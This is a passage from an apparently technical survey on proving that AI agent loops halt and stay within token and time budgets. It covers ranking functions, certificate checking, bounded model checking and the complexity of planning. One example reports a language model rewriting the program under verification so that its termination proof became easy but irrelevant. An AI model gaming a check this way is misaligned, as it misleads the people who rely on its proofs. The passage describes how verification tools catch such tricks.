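Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion for agents with bounded context, values and running time. Deciding whether such agents are safe is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and every known method can take exponential time. Halting also doesn't show whether a rewrite was worthwhile. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) concludes that no universal certifier can determine whether a proposed modification improves an agent.

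### Where the two sides still differ

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that bounded schemes can fall outside his theorem, but he sees a drawback in each. Allowing only a fixed set of changes limits the agent's capacity for self-improvement. Requiring the agent to attach a proof to each change excludes good changes whose proofs are too complex, and the agent has to wait while the proof is checked. An agent that plans only k steps ahead can't account for later consequences. In his view, a designer always gives up generality, a prompt verdict or an exact guarantee.

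This sacrifice is small for a budget. An agent under a step limit is no longer fully general in his sense, but it loses only the runs that would have exceeded the limit, which the owner had already ruled out. The loss may be much greater for safety, because no simple count separates harmful runs from useful ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues and CSER also disagree about how much an AI can be restricted and still be useful. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that problems such as epidemics and climate change rule out the restrictions that formal verification needs. CSER replies that even an AI that surpasses people at every task they routinely face wouldn't need to run arbitrary programs. The counter lets the agent run any program for a limited time, so it largely avoids this dispute for halting.

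The proof assumes that a capable agent can't access the counter. None of these theorems settles whether that is true. It depends on the operating system, the hardware and whoever has permission to raise the limit.

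## Proving that a fixed loop halts, and at what cost

The program `run` halts because `k` is a whole number that falls by one in every round. Many loops without such a counter halt for a similar reason, which termination analysis tries to find, usually with an automatic tool. If a loop provably ends by itself, nobody has to kill it halfway through a file edit. The proof often also shows how many rounds the loop can take, so the owner knows where to set the limit. These methods apply to code that doesn't change while it runs, such as the example agent's loop between two self-modifications.

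### Ranking functions

A ranking function gives every state of a loop a value that falls in each round and cannot fall for ever. If a loop makes at most 30 model calls, the number of calls left is a ranking function. Non-negative whole numbers work as values because they form a well-founded order, meaning they contain no infinite descending sequence. Fractions don't work because they can fall for ever. If a harness starts with $16 and spends half of its remaining money on each retry, the remainder falls to $8, $4, $2 and so on but never reaches zero, so the retries never end. If the harness rounds the remainder down to whole cents, the money runs out after 11 retries.

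A proof that a loop halts must hold for every possible value of the inputs that the loop does not control. Researchers test verification tools on C programs that get these inputs from a special function that may return any integer, and an analyst can treat a model's reply the same way. The bisheng loop that Hou and colleagues analysed then has no ranking function, because it runs for ever if the model requests a tool in every reply. If the model is only likely to stop requesting tools, the proof needs to use probabilities instead.

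Every deterministic program that halts has a ranking function, since the number of rounds left can serve as one. But Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* that searching through all possible functions is as hard as the halting problem. Tools therefore search limited classes, such as linear expressions, which multiply each variable by a fixed number and add the results.

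### A loop with jobs and retries

The following harness works through 10 jobs and allows three retries per job. When a job succeeds or fails for the fourth time, the harness moves on to the next job and resets the number of remaining retries to three.

```
jobs, retries = 10, 3
while jobs > 0:
    done = attempt_job()
    if done or retries == 0:
        jobs, retries = jobs - 1, 3
    else:
        retries = retries - 1
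```

The pair (jobs left, retries left) is a ranking function, although neither variable is one by itself. The number of jobs stays the same during a retry, and the number of retries goes back up to three when a job ends. But the pair falls in every round if we compare pairs in lexicographic order, the order of words in a dictionary. The second numbers matter only if the first numbers are equal, so going from (7, 0) to (6, 3) is a fall. The pair cannot fall forever, because the number of jobs can fall only 10 times, and between two of those falls the retries can only go down.

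Each job takes at most four attempts, so the loop takes at most 40 rounds. The same bound follows from the quantity 4 × jobs + retries − 3, which starts at 40, falls by at least one each round, and is at least one while any job remains.

A falling pair does not always give such a bound. If the model can choose any number of retries for the next job, the pair still falls in every round, so the loop still halts, but no budget fixed in advance is enough for every run.

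The proof fails if a job can add another job, as when an agent fixes one bug and discovers another. A successful attempt could then raise the pair from (7, 1) to (7, 3). The loop can also run forever, which the failed proof doesn't show by itself. If every job succeeds on its first attempt and adds another, the number of jobs stays at 10.

A third counter repairs the proof. If the harness allows five additions in total, the triple (additions left, jobs left, retries left) falls in every round. There can then be at most 15 jobs, which take at most 60 rounds. A designer could limit the nesting instead. If each of the 10 original jobs may create up to three smaller ones, each of those up to three more, and the smallest none, there are at most 10 × (1 + 3 + 9) = 130 jobs and 520 rounds. If the designer limited the nesting but not how many jobs each job creates, the loop would still halt, but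 the number of rounds would again have no bound fixed in advance.

### Loops that need several arguments

Some short loops make progress in a less obvious way. Li and colleagues use this one, in which x and y can start as any whole numbers:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

If x starts at 5 and y at −2, x takes the values 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2. It rises while y is negative and falls once y is positive. Li and colleagues prove that no linear expression ax + by + c is a ranking function for this loop. In each round the expression falls by ay − b. If a is not zero, this amount is negative for some values of y, so the expression sometimes rises. If a is zero, the expression falls only when b is negative, and it then drops below zero before the loop ends if x starts large enough.

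The loop does have a multiphase ranking function, which is a list of quantities that fall in sequence. The first quantity, here −y, falls until it is negative and stays negative, and then the second, here x, falls. This proof treats x and y as mathematical integers, which have no maximum. Python's integers have no maximum either, but C's do, so Li and colleagues leave overflow in C programs to a separate check.

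Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko showed in 2004 that a proof can also use several quantities without ordering them. In their method, a program halts if at least one quantity on a finite list has fallen between every earlier point of a run and every later one, and none of the quantities can fall forever. They call a relation that holds between every earlier and every later state a transition invariant. In the loop with retries, for example, any later state has either fewer jobs left or the same number of jobs and fewer retries.

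Comparing only neighbouring points would not be enough. Suppose a coding agent and a reviewer pass one job back and forth between two queues. Every move shortens one of the queues, yet the job can circulate forever. Comparing points two moves apart shows no decrease, because both queues are back to their earlier lengths.

The proof that the method is sound uses Ramsey's theorem. If a run never ended, we could label each pair of points in it with a quantity that falls from the earlier point to the later one. There are finitely many labels, so the theorem gives an infinite sequence of points whose pairs all have the same label. That quantity would fall forever along the sequence, which is impossible.

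Podelski and Rybalchenko built this idea into Terminator with Byron Cook of Microsoft Research, and they applied the tool to Windows device drivers. Terminator starts with an empty list of ranking functions and looks for a path that returns to the same place in the code without decreasing any function on the list. It then looks for a ranking function for that path alone, adds it to the list and searches again. If no such path remains, the program being checked halts. If Terminator finds no ranking function for a path, it reports the path as a possible endless loop. Each ranking function is simple to find because it covers only one path, but the finished list does not directly bound the number of rounds of the loop.

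In 2001, Chin Soon Lee, Neil Jones and Amir Ben-Amram published the size-change principle, which can be used to prove that functions that call one another halt. For each call, the analysis records which of the values passed on are certainly smaller than a value the caller received, and which are certainly no larger. The program halts if every infinite sequence of calls would make some value fall infinitely often without ever rising. For instance, a planner function may pass a list of subtasks to a worker function, which removes one subtask and passes the rest back to the planner. Each round shortens the list, so the calls must end.

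The size-change principle also proves that the Ackermann function, a standard example of extremely fast growth, halts on all inputs. Its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits, and the usual recursive program needs at least roughly that value in steps. A correct proof that a program halts therefore doesn't show that it will halt within a practical budget.

### Proofs that a loop never ends

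When a tool finds no ranking function, the loop may be endless or the tool may be too weak. A proof that the loop can run forever settles which. The simplest such proof is a lasso, a finite path from the start that leads into a repeating cycle. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) describes a method that translates C programs into digital circuits, so that hardware-checking tools can look for a lasso that never reaches the end of the program. The method also turns the search for an endless run into a search for a finite one. A common way to do this is to store a copy of one state and look for a run that returns to it.

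A run forms a lasso of this kind only if it returns to exactly the same state, and an agent that resends its history never does, because the history grows with every call. A recurrent set can cover such cases. It is a set of reachable states, each of which can lead to another state in the set. In the version of the harness in which jobs add jobs, the states with at least one job left form a recurrent set, since a successful attempt that adds a job always leads to another such state. The recurrent set is a finite description of an infinite run, and a checker has to confirm only one round of it.

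An owner may also want to know which inputs make the program run for ever, so that the harness can reject them. Sultan and colleagues call a condition on the inputs a sound divergence precondition if the program runs for ever on every input that meets it. A sound condition is exact if no other inputs make the program run for ever. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two leading models in their tests, write exact conditions for 40 short programs, and it succeeded on the first attempt in 87% of cases. On 40 programs involving products and squares, the figure was 77%. One common error was to write a condition that was sound but not exact. Such a condition still identifies a real fault, but a harness that filters inputs with it could loop for ever on an input the condition leaves out.

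### From rounds to tokens

A ranking function bounds the number of rounds, but the budget is measured in tokens, and one round may use many more tokens than another. A cost recurrence expresses the resource use of a run in terms of that of a shorter run. If each attempt in the loop with retries makes one model call of at most 20,000 tokens, then n rounds use at most 20,000 tokens more than n − 1 rounds. The 40 rounds therefore use at most 800,000 tokens.

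The calls in one task of the example agent are less uniform, because the harness resends the history every time. Suppose the first call uses 4,000 tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes, and each later call uses 500 more than the one before. The 30 calls then use

30 × 4,000 + 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 120,000 + 217,500 = 337,500 tokens.

The last call uses 18,500 tokens, within the limit of 20,000 for one call. Multiplying that limit by 30 gives a flat ceiling of 600,000 tokens, almost twice as much.

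The lower figure, 337,500, is valid only if no call adds more than 500 tokens to the history, and the log of a single failed test can be much longer than that. If the harness shortens replies and tool results to keep each addition within 500 tokens, 337,500 is a proven bound. Otherwise it is an estimate, and a certificate should use 600,000, which assumes only that each call stays within its own limit.

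The total for n calls is 4,000n + 250n(n − 1) tokens, which grows with the square of n. Cutting the limit from 30 calls to 15 would therefore reduce the total to 112,500 tokens, a third of the original, while the flat ceiling would fall only by half.

The room left for the history can also serve as a ranking function, because it shrinks with every call. If every call adds at least 500 tokens, the history reaches its limit of 20,000 by the 33rd call and no further call fits, so the loop would end even without a counter. But some harnesses summarise a long history, which restores the room just as finishing a job restores the retries. The proof then works only if the number of summaries is also limited.

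### Potentials

Multiplying the worst-case resource use of one round by the number of rounds can give a bound far above what the loop can actually use. Suppose an agent runs for 30 rounds. In each round it may add one file to a queue, and it may also test every file in the queue, at one minute per file, and then empty it. A single round could take 30 minutes, so multiplication gives a bound of 900 minutes. But the agent adds at most 30 files and tests each at most once, so testing takes at most 30 minutes in total.

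Amortized analysis, which Robert Tarjan set out in 1985, makes this reasoning systematic. It assigns each state a nonnegative number, called its potential, which must fall in every round by at least the amount of the resource that round uses. The starting potential therefore bounds the resource use of the whole run. For the test queue, the potential can be the number of files in the queue plus the number of rounds left. This sum starts at 30. A round that only adds a file takes no testing time and leaves the potential unchanged, while testing a file takes one minute and lowers the potential by one.

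A potential resembles a ranking function, except that it falls by at least the cost of the round instead of by at least one. It can also give the exact total for the resent history. If n calls remain and the next one uses h tokens, let the potential be

n × h + 250 × n × (n − 1).

At the start, n is 30 and h is 4,000, so the potential is 337,500. Each call lowers n by one and raises h by 500, and a line of algebra shows that the potential falls by exactly the value h had before the call. Anyone can check this formula once, for all values of n and h, without adding up what each call uses.

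Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost showed in 2003 how to find potentials automatically. Their method gives each item in a data structure an unknown amount of potential, derives from the program the inequalities that these amounts must satisfy, and solves them by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution to such a system. Jan Hoffmann and colleagues extended this method to polynomial bounds, such as the quadratic formula above, and built it into a tool called Resource Aware ML. The amounts the tool finds are themselves a certificate, because anyone can check that they satisfy the inequalities. But Resource Aware ML analyses programs in the functional language OCaml, so it cannot analyse a Python harness directly.

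### From rounds to seconds

Time is harder to bound than tokens because the time an instruction takes can depend on what the processor did before it. Engineers of systems with strict deadlines, such as aircraft controls, use worst-case execution time analysis. They start with a limit on the number of iterations of each loop, which a ranking function can supply. They then use a model of the processor to find the longest time each branch-free stretch of code could take, and combine these times to find the slowest path through the program.

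This method needs a detailed model of the hardware, which an agent's owner doesn't have when the language model runs on someone else's servers. The example agent instead has a 120-second limit on each call to the language model. If that limit is enforced, 30 calls made one after another take at most an hour. Tools and the harness's own work take additional time and need their own limits.

### How well the tools do

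SV-COMP, the annual competition whose 2025 tasks Sultan and colleagues used, measures how often automatic tools reach a correct verdict. The termination category of the 2026 edition, the *15th Competition on Software Verification*, contained 2,146 C programs, of which 1,346 halt on every input and 800 do not. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*). The table gives the scores of the three best tools in that category. It also includes two smaller sets of termination tasks from a different category, one from Linux device drivers and one from uthash, a C library for storing and looking up data.

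| Set of programs | Programs | Highest possible score | PROTON | UAutomizer | AProVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination category | 2,146 | 3,734 | 3,368 | 2,616 | 2,077 |
| Linux device drivers | 215 | 257 | 37 | 201 | not run |
| uthash | 32 | 64 | 54 | 0 | not run |

The category score gives equal weight to four groups of programs of very different sizes, so it doesn't measure how many tasks a tool solved. PROTON reached 90% of the maximum, but on the device drivers it scored less than a fifth as much as UAutomizer, which scored nothing on uthash. A tool's overall rank is a poor guide to how it would do on a particular harness, especially one in Python, since all these programs are in C.

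On the 2025 tasks that Sultan and colleagues used, GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, both behind PROTON and ahead of UAutomizer. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the set of tasks changed between the two years. Requiring all ten samples to agree had a large effect on the weaker models. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, scored 225 with one sample per program and 2,895 with ten, because the requirement removed many wrong verdicts, which carry heavy penalties.

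GPT-5's samples disagreed on only 3% of the programs. It made most of its errors on programs with several threads running at once, and almost none on simple loops, arrays and recursion. All the models' scores fell as the programs became longer. These results are reassuring for a short harness that runs one step at a time, but much less so for one that runs several agents in parallel.

The models were far worse at supporting their verdicts. When either model correctly identified an endless program, its description of an endless run passed the check only about 41% of the time. Most of the rejected descriptions failed because their content was invalid, since GPT-5 made no formatting errors and Claude made them in only about 5% of cases.

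### Why the certificate matters more than the verdict

According to Beyer and Strejček, the competition's 2026 rules left a similar gap for programs that halt, because a verdict of "halts" needed only to match the expected answer, with no confirmation by another tool. The competition had a format for certificates of halting, but so few tools could check them that the results did not affect the score. Sultan and colleagues report that PROTON looks for endless runs and falls back on checks that give high confidence that the program halts. A high score therefore shows that a tool is usually right about programs with known answers, but it does not provide a certificate that the owner of a new program could check.

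Finding a ranking function can take a long search full of guesses and shortcuts, any of which may contain a bug, but the finished function is open to a separate and usually much simpler check. Blanqui and Ly (2012), in *Automated verification of termination certificates*, illustrate this with a program that adds whole numbers. It represents 0 as zero, 1 as succ(zero), 2 as succ(succ(zero)) and so on, and it has two rules:

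- Replace add(zero, y) with y.
- Replace add(succ(x), y) with succ(add(x, y)).

The proof that the replacements must end assigns every expression a numerical value. Zero has the value 1, succ(x) has the value x + 1, and add(x, y) has the value 2x + y. The first rule lowers the value from 2 + y to y, and the second lowers it from 2x + y + 2 to 2x + y + 1. Checking these formulas takes only school algebra, though finding them may take some ingenuity.

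A certificate checker can also have bugs, so Blanqui and Ly write theirs in Coq, the proof checker used for the five-state busy beaver result, and set out to prove that a program halts whenever the checker accepts its certificate. Coq can then convert the checker into an ordinary program that runs quickly. The checking function is certain to halt, as is every function that Coq accepts. The proof does not cover the code that reads the certificate from a file, so a sceptic still has to trust that code, the conversion and Coq itself, which is much less to trust than a complete analysis tool.

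With a checker in place, a language model can safely do the guessing. Li and colleagues built a system called RAINFALL in which the model receives a C program with four marked gaps. It fills them with code that records the value of a proposed ranking function before and after each round, and with statements that the value falls. Three checks follow, which the model has no part in:

1. The system compares the program with the original. In one example, a model had replaced `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1`, which made the proof easy but irrelevant.
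2. The system checks that the statements are complete. One proposal for the same loop omitted the condition that the second quantity must fall, so an endless program could have passed.
3. UAutomizer tries to prove that the statements hold in every run. When a model proposed −y followed by x − 2, UAutomizer found a run, starting from x = 1 and y = 1, in which both quantities were already negative at the start of a round.

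If a check fails, the system sends the reason back to the model, which can retry up to five times. In the third example, the model then gave the correct answer, −y followed by x. The completed program, with its statements, is the certificate.

Li and colleagues tested RAINFALL on 358 programs that are known to halt. Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it certified 333 of them, while PROTON solved 311. Together, the two solved 346. On a subset of 170 programs, RAINFALL certified 163 with GPT-5.5 and 160 with Claude Opus 4.7, so the choice among strong models made little difference to the number certified. The average cost per program on this subset ranged from 1.5 cents with DeepSeek to 29 cents with Claude.

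Each of these programs has only one loop, and the models may have seen some of them in training. The success rate could therefore overstate how well the models would do on new programs. Earlier exposure cannot make a false certificate pass, though, because the checks don't depend on how the model found its answer. Slow checking accounted for at least three of DeepSeek's nine failures on the 170 programs. In those cases the model had found a valid ranking function, but UAutomizer could not confirm it within 60 seconds and needed up to ten minutes.

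An agent that edits itself needs a check like RAINFALL's first one. The agent's next version may let jobs add jobs, so anyone relying on a certificate for the loop with retries must also compare the code the certificate covers with the code about to run.

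## Bounded model checking of runs up to a fixed length

Bounded model checking examines every run of a program up to a chosen length, for all inputs at once. It needs no argument for why a loop ends, so it can be used when a tool finds no ranking function and may leave termination undecided. Checking a budget does not require a proof that covers any number of iterations, because a run that is still going at the limit has already failed to halt within the budget. Armin Biere and colleagues introduced the method in 1999 to find faults in chip designs, and programmers now use it on software too.

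### From a loop to a formula

The checker first copies the loop body k times in sequence to turn the loop into straight-line code. It then translates the copies into a logical formula and adds the negation of the claim. A program called a solver searches for values that make the combined formula true. Any values it finds describe a run that breaks the claim, called a counterexample. If no such values exist, no run within the k copies breaks the claim.

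The following loop asks a model for a plan and is supposed to give up after three attempts.

```
attempts = 0
while attempts < 3:
    reply = call_model()
    attempts = attempts + 1
    if not parses(reply):
        attempts = 0
    elif passes_checks(reply):
        break
```

If the harness cannot parse a reply as a plan, it starts over and, because of a mistake by the developer, also resets the counter. According to *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026), bugs in agents are common where the harness and the model interact.

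Each attempt ends in a plan that passes the checks, a plan that fails them, or a parse error. To test the claim that the loop makes at most three attempts, the checker looks for a run that begins a fourth. Let a1 be the value of the counter after the first attempt, a2 its value after the second, and so on. The formula is then:

```
a0 = 0
a1 = 0 if attempt 1 is a parse error, otherwise a0 + 1
a2 = 0 if attempt 2 is a parse error, otherwise a1 + 1
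a3 = 0 if attempt 3 is a parse error, otherwise a2 + 1
a0 < 3, a1 < 3, a2 < 3, and no attempt passes the checks
a3 < 3
```

The last line is the negated claim, and the other lines describe three copies of the loop body. Three parse errors satisfy the formula because they leave the counter at zero, so a fourth attempt begins. Seven of the eight possible sequences of three failures satisfy it. The exception is three plans that parse but fail the checks, so a tester who tried only such plans would never see the fault.

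Once the developer removes the reset, both kinds of failure add one to the counter, so a3 is 3. The formula now requires 3 < 3, so no values satisfy it. Every run therefore ends after at most three attempts, whatever the model outputs.

Some harnesses restore a counter on purpose. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes workflows in which a failed step can send work back to a finished step and give that step new attempts. The proof that such a workflow halts requires a single limit on repairs for the whole workflow, just as two agents that answer each other need a shared count.

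### What a search to depth k settles

An unwinding assertion is the condition that the loop has no rounds left to run after the last copy. In the retry loop, this means that a3 is at least 3. CBMC, a widely used checker for C programs, can add such assertions automatically. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) demonstrate this in *CBMC* on a binary search through 16 numbers, which halves the range in each round. The assertion holds with an unwinding limit of six, which proves a bound on the number of rounds. It fails with any lower limit, and CBMC can then print a run that needs more rounds.

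Without the assertion, the checker does not check anything that happens after the last copy. "No counterexample up to k" then means only that no run goes wrong within k rounds. In Kroening and colleagues' example of a program that manages a lock, CBMC misses a fault with an unwinding limit of one but finds it with a limit of two. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024) describes another checker, which outputs "true" only if the copies cover every round the loops can make. If they don't, and it has found no fault, it outputs "unknown".

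Searching an agent's runs to depth k is enough to check the claim that it halts within k steps. Any run that breaks the claim is still going after k steps, so the search either finds such a run or proves that there is none. This works for any finite-state model, a description of the program in which every variable has finitely many possible values. For many other claims, it is hard to know how large k should be. For example, an agent may delete the wrong file for the first time in step k + 1.

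A search to a fixed depth doesn't settle whether a program eventually halts. A run that is still going after k steps may end at the next step or never, and a larger k leaves the same doubt about the runs that outlast it. For a finite-state model, raising k one step at a time does eventually produce an answer, as Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003) explain in *Bounded Model Checking*. The checker either reaches a depth by which every run has halted or finds a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state and so can go on for ever. The faulty retry loop, for example, returns to its starting state after a single parse error. But the checker may have to search very deep, and a finite-state model can include an agent's history only if the length of that history is limited.

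A depth at which the absence of counterexamples proves a claim for runs of any length is a completeness threshold. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) gives thresholds for two simple kinds of claim:

- For a claim that something is always true, the diameter is enough. This is the greatest distance between two states, measured along the shortest path.
- For a claim that something eventually happens, such as halting, the threshold is the recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that never visits a state twice.

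The recurrence diameter can be much larger than the diameter. If a model has 1,000 states and each leads directly to all the others, the diameter is 1 and the recurrence diameter is 999. The recurrence diameter is also hard to compute. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for a model that lists every state, and harder still for the compact descriptions people use in practice. Checking that an agent halts within k steps doesn't require this computation, because the threshold is k.

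### Proofs that need fewer copies

If a loop may run a million times, copying its body a million times is impractical. k-induction can often prove a claim about such a loop from a few copies. Rocha, Ismail and colleagues (2015), in *Model Checking Embedded C Software using k-Induction and Invariants*, divide the method into three checks:

1. The base case looks for a run that breaks the claim within the first k rounds.
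2. The forward condition tests whether every run has ended by then, as an unwinding assertion does.
3. The inductive step tests whether the claim, if it holds for k rounds in a row, must also hold in the next round. Those k rounds may start from any state, including states that no real run reaches.

If the base case finds no counterexample and either of the other checks succeeds, the claim is true for runs of any length. Otherwise the checker tries a larger k.

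Suppose a harness makes a model call only while its counter is below a million, and adds one to the counter after each call. The counter starts at zero, and if it is at most a million before a round, it is at most a million afterwards. Checking one copy of the loop is therefore enough to prove that the counter never exceeds a million. Since the counter also rises in every round, the loop ends within a million rounds.

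Other claims need a larger k. For example, a harness might alternate between planning and acting but still contain an old debug mode that switches the call limit off in the next round. Neither planning nor acting leads to debug mode, so the claim that the limit is always on is true. The inductive step still fails for k = 1, because it may start in debug mode while the limit is on. For k = 2, it must start with two consecutive rounds in which the limit is on. The limit could be off in the third round only if the second were in debug mode. That would require the first to be in debug mode too, which would have switched the limit off in the second, so the step succeeds.

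### Thirty calls with four outcomes

Suppose each of the example agent's 30 model calls can lead to a successful tool run, a failed tool run, a parse error or a timeout, and the loop continues after any of these. There are then 4^30, or about 10^18, possible sequences of outcomes. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years.

The formula contains only 30 copies of the loop body, and 60 yes-or-no variables can represent the outcomes. If every outcome adds one to the counter, the solver can derive, without trying any sequence of outcomes, that the counter is 30 after 30 calls. When outcomes matter, the solver chooses values for some variables and derives their consequences. If these lead to a contradiction, the solver finds which choices caused it and adds a rule that excludes that combination. A contradiction that leaves 40 variables undecided rules out 2^40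 cases, about a trillion, at once.

This saving is not guaranteed, and the worst case still takes exponential time. In 2003, Biere and colleagues reported that solvers could usually check no more than 60 to 80 steps of a typical chip design. In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026), Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues collected 2,005 verification tasks from 24 open-source projects in C and Rust. They ran each task with limits of 15 minutes and six gigabytes of memory, and extended the limits for some. In all, 97.2% of the tasks finished, with a median time of 0.62 seconds.

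Most of these tasks were small, however. Developers had set explicit loop bounds in 54% of them, and the median of the largest bound in each task was two. The highest was 1,515, so 30 model calls would be unusual but within the range that developers try. Two tasks failed only their unwinding assertions because their bounds were too low to cover every round. The amount of code was a poor guide to difficulty, since tasks covering similar numbers of lines could differ in time by a factor of up to 10,000.

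### Replacing the language model with a free choice

A formula describing a language model with billions of weights would be far too large to solve, so the analyst replaces each call to the model with a free choice among possible results. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes work that does this by treating the model as an oracle, a component that may return any answer, within a finite-state machine. In CBMC, for example, the analyst can represent the four outcomes above with an arbitrary whole number and add an assumption that restricts it to values from 1 to 4.

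The analyst must also decide which parts of each reply to model. Checking the token budget requires the length of the history but not its words. To check the bound of 337,500 tokens for one task of the example agent, the analyst lets the history grow by any number of tokens from 0 to 500 at each call after the first. The solver then searches for 29 additions that bring the total above the bound, and finds none. As before, the result holds only if the harness enforces the limit of 500.

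Free choice allows sequences that a real model would almost never produce, such as 30 parse errors in a row. A counterexample may therefore be very unlikely in practice, but it still disproves a claim about every run. The advantage is that the proof still holds if the owner switches to a different model, provided that the harness and the list of possible outcomes remain correct.

Added assumptions can make the result worthless. For example, if the analyst assumes that every reply parses, the faulty retry loop passes the check. Kroening and colleagues warn that a check passes without testing anything if no value can satisfy an assumption. Such mistakes occur in published projects. Kolyakov and colleagues found errors in the claims or assumptions of 35 tasks. The three kinds of error they discuss in detail affected 21 tasks, all of which passed. In one Rust project, a condition that was always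 true had excluded every input from the proof.

### Checks on agent workflows

CBMC reads C, and a similar checker called Kani reads Rust, so a harness written in Python must be translated first. A proof about the translation is valid for the original only if both behave the same way. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) reports that translating even a small agent workflow by hand for a general-purpose model checker takes hours. Their tool avoids this by extracting a graph of the workflow's steps from four common agent frameworks. It then checks, among other things, that every step the agent can reach has a path to an exit. They tested it on 18 workflows they had built themselves, and 27% had structural defects such as dead ends. The checks took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 steps.

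This is an exhaustive graph search that does not copy loops or count rounds. The faulty retry loop would pass the exit check because every step has a path to the exit, even though a run might never take it. Verifying the three-attempt limit requires a model that includes the counter.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses bounded model checking to write tests of whether agents follow office procedures. A language model reads part of a manual and produces two separate descriptions of its rules. One lists checks on the agent's tool calls, such as whether it looks up the inventory before assigning someone to collect an item from the warehouse. The other describes how each tool call changes the situation. A solver then searches for sequences of tool calls, up to a fixed length, on which the two descriptions disagree. Any disagreement points to an error in at least one description,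 which the system then tries to repair. Anand and colleagues produced 285 tasks in six domains this way, some from manuals of more than 50 pages. The search checks the rules for an agent, not whether the agent halts. The rules also apply to sequences of any length, so two descriptions that agree up to the chosen length may still disagree on longer ones.

Language models can also prepare the verification. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) presents a system in which agents write the claims and the surrounding set-up for unannotated code, and a bounded model checker tests the claims. As with the ranking functions that Li and colleagues obtained from language models, the proof doesn't depend on the language model's judgement, but someone still has to confirm that the claim is the right one.

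A version that edits its own loop needs a new check, but repeating checks after every edit is already routine for ordinary software. *Kani* (2026) reports that the project to verify Rust's standard library runs more than 16,000 checks every time the code changes.

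## Planning loops that end only when they succeed

A checker that examines every run up to a fixed length needs a limit on that length, and many planning loops have none. The harness requests a plan, tests it, and repeats until a plan passes or the model signals that it has finished. A proof that such a loop halts has to establish that a plan exists and that the loop eventually finds it. For planners that search through an explicit list of actions, researchers know in some detail when an algorithm can decide whether a plan exists. When a language model proposes the plans, usually the most anyone can prove is a probabilistic statement that depends on assumed numbers.

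### Searching a finite set of states

In propositional planning, the world consists of finitely many conditions, each true or false, such as "the tests pass". An action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which make some conditions true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where every goal holds. Researchers call this STRIPS planning, after a planner from 1971.

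With n conditions there are 2^n states. If a plan passes through the same state twice, the planner can cut out everything in between, so a solvable problem always has a plan of at most 2^n − 1 actions. An algorithm can therefore decide whether a plan exists. A search that records each state it reaches will run out of new states and stop, with or without a plan, but one that only tries longer and longer sequences stops if there is a plan and otherwise runs forever.

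The record of states may not fit in memory, since 30 conditions already allow about a billion states. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) describes a method that needs very little memory. To check whether a plan of at most N actions leads from one state to another, it tries every state as a possible midpoint and looks for a plan of at most N/2 actions on each side. For 30 conditions, 30 halvings reduce the problem to single actions, so the method stores only a few dozen states at a time. But it doesn't save the results of earlier searches, and in the worst case it repeats itself about 10^280 times.

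Bylander proves that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, like the safety question that Franco and Gershenson studied. The proof turns a Turing machine with a limited tape into a planning problem. The conditions record the machine's state, its head position and the symbol in each cell, and each rule becomes a separate action for each cell. A plan then exists exactly when the machine reaches its accepting state.

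Simpler actions don't necessarily make the problem easier. It remains PSPACE-complete if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. For one precondition and one effect, it is NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it is NP-complete (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, investigates whether every solvable problem of this kind has a short plan.

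If actions can make conditions true but never false, each useful action makes at least one more condition true, so the shortest plan has no more actions than there are conditions. That number can serve as the agent's limit. For example, if an agent has to create 50 files and can't change or delete any, a limit of 50 actions leaves room for a successful plan. Finding the plan can still be hard, because making one condition true may block another action. Bylander shows that this version of the planning problem is NP-complete.

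### Splitting tasks into subtasks

Many agents plan by splitting a task into smaller ones. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning formalises this. A method replaces a compound task, such as "fix the bug", with a list of subtasks, and the planner keeps applying methods until only actions remain. A method may reintroduce the task it replaces, for instance when fixing one bug requires fixing another first.

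No algorithm can decide in general whether such a problem has a plan, even with finitely many states. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) prove this in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* with two context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that build strings by repeatedly replacing symbols:

1. Write each grammar's rules as methods, so that splitting a compound task builds a string and each action adds one letter.
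2. Start with two compound tasks, one for each grammar, and allow the planner to interleave their actions.
3. Use a condition called "turn" to make the two tasks alternate, and further conditions to make the second task repeat each letter that the first has just added.
4. A plan now exists exactly when both grammars can build the same string, and no algorithm can decide that for every pair of grammars.

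The argument that worked for propositional planning fails here because a compound task may require actions that revisit the same state many times, so the planner cannot cut out repeated states. A search can still confirm that a plan exists by finding one, but if no plan exists, it may split tasks forever.

Erol and colleagues give two restrictions that make the problem decidable. The first assigns each task a level and lets methods produce only tasks of lower levels, as the limit on nested jobs did in the loop with retries. The second requires the planner to finish each task before starting the next, so subtasks of different tasks cannot interleave. The example agent works on one task at a time, so it meets the second restriction as long as it doesn't interleave subtasks within a task.

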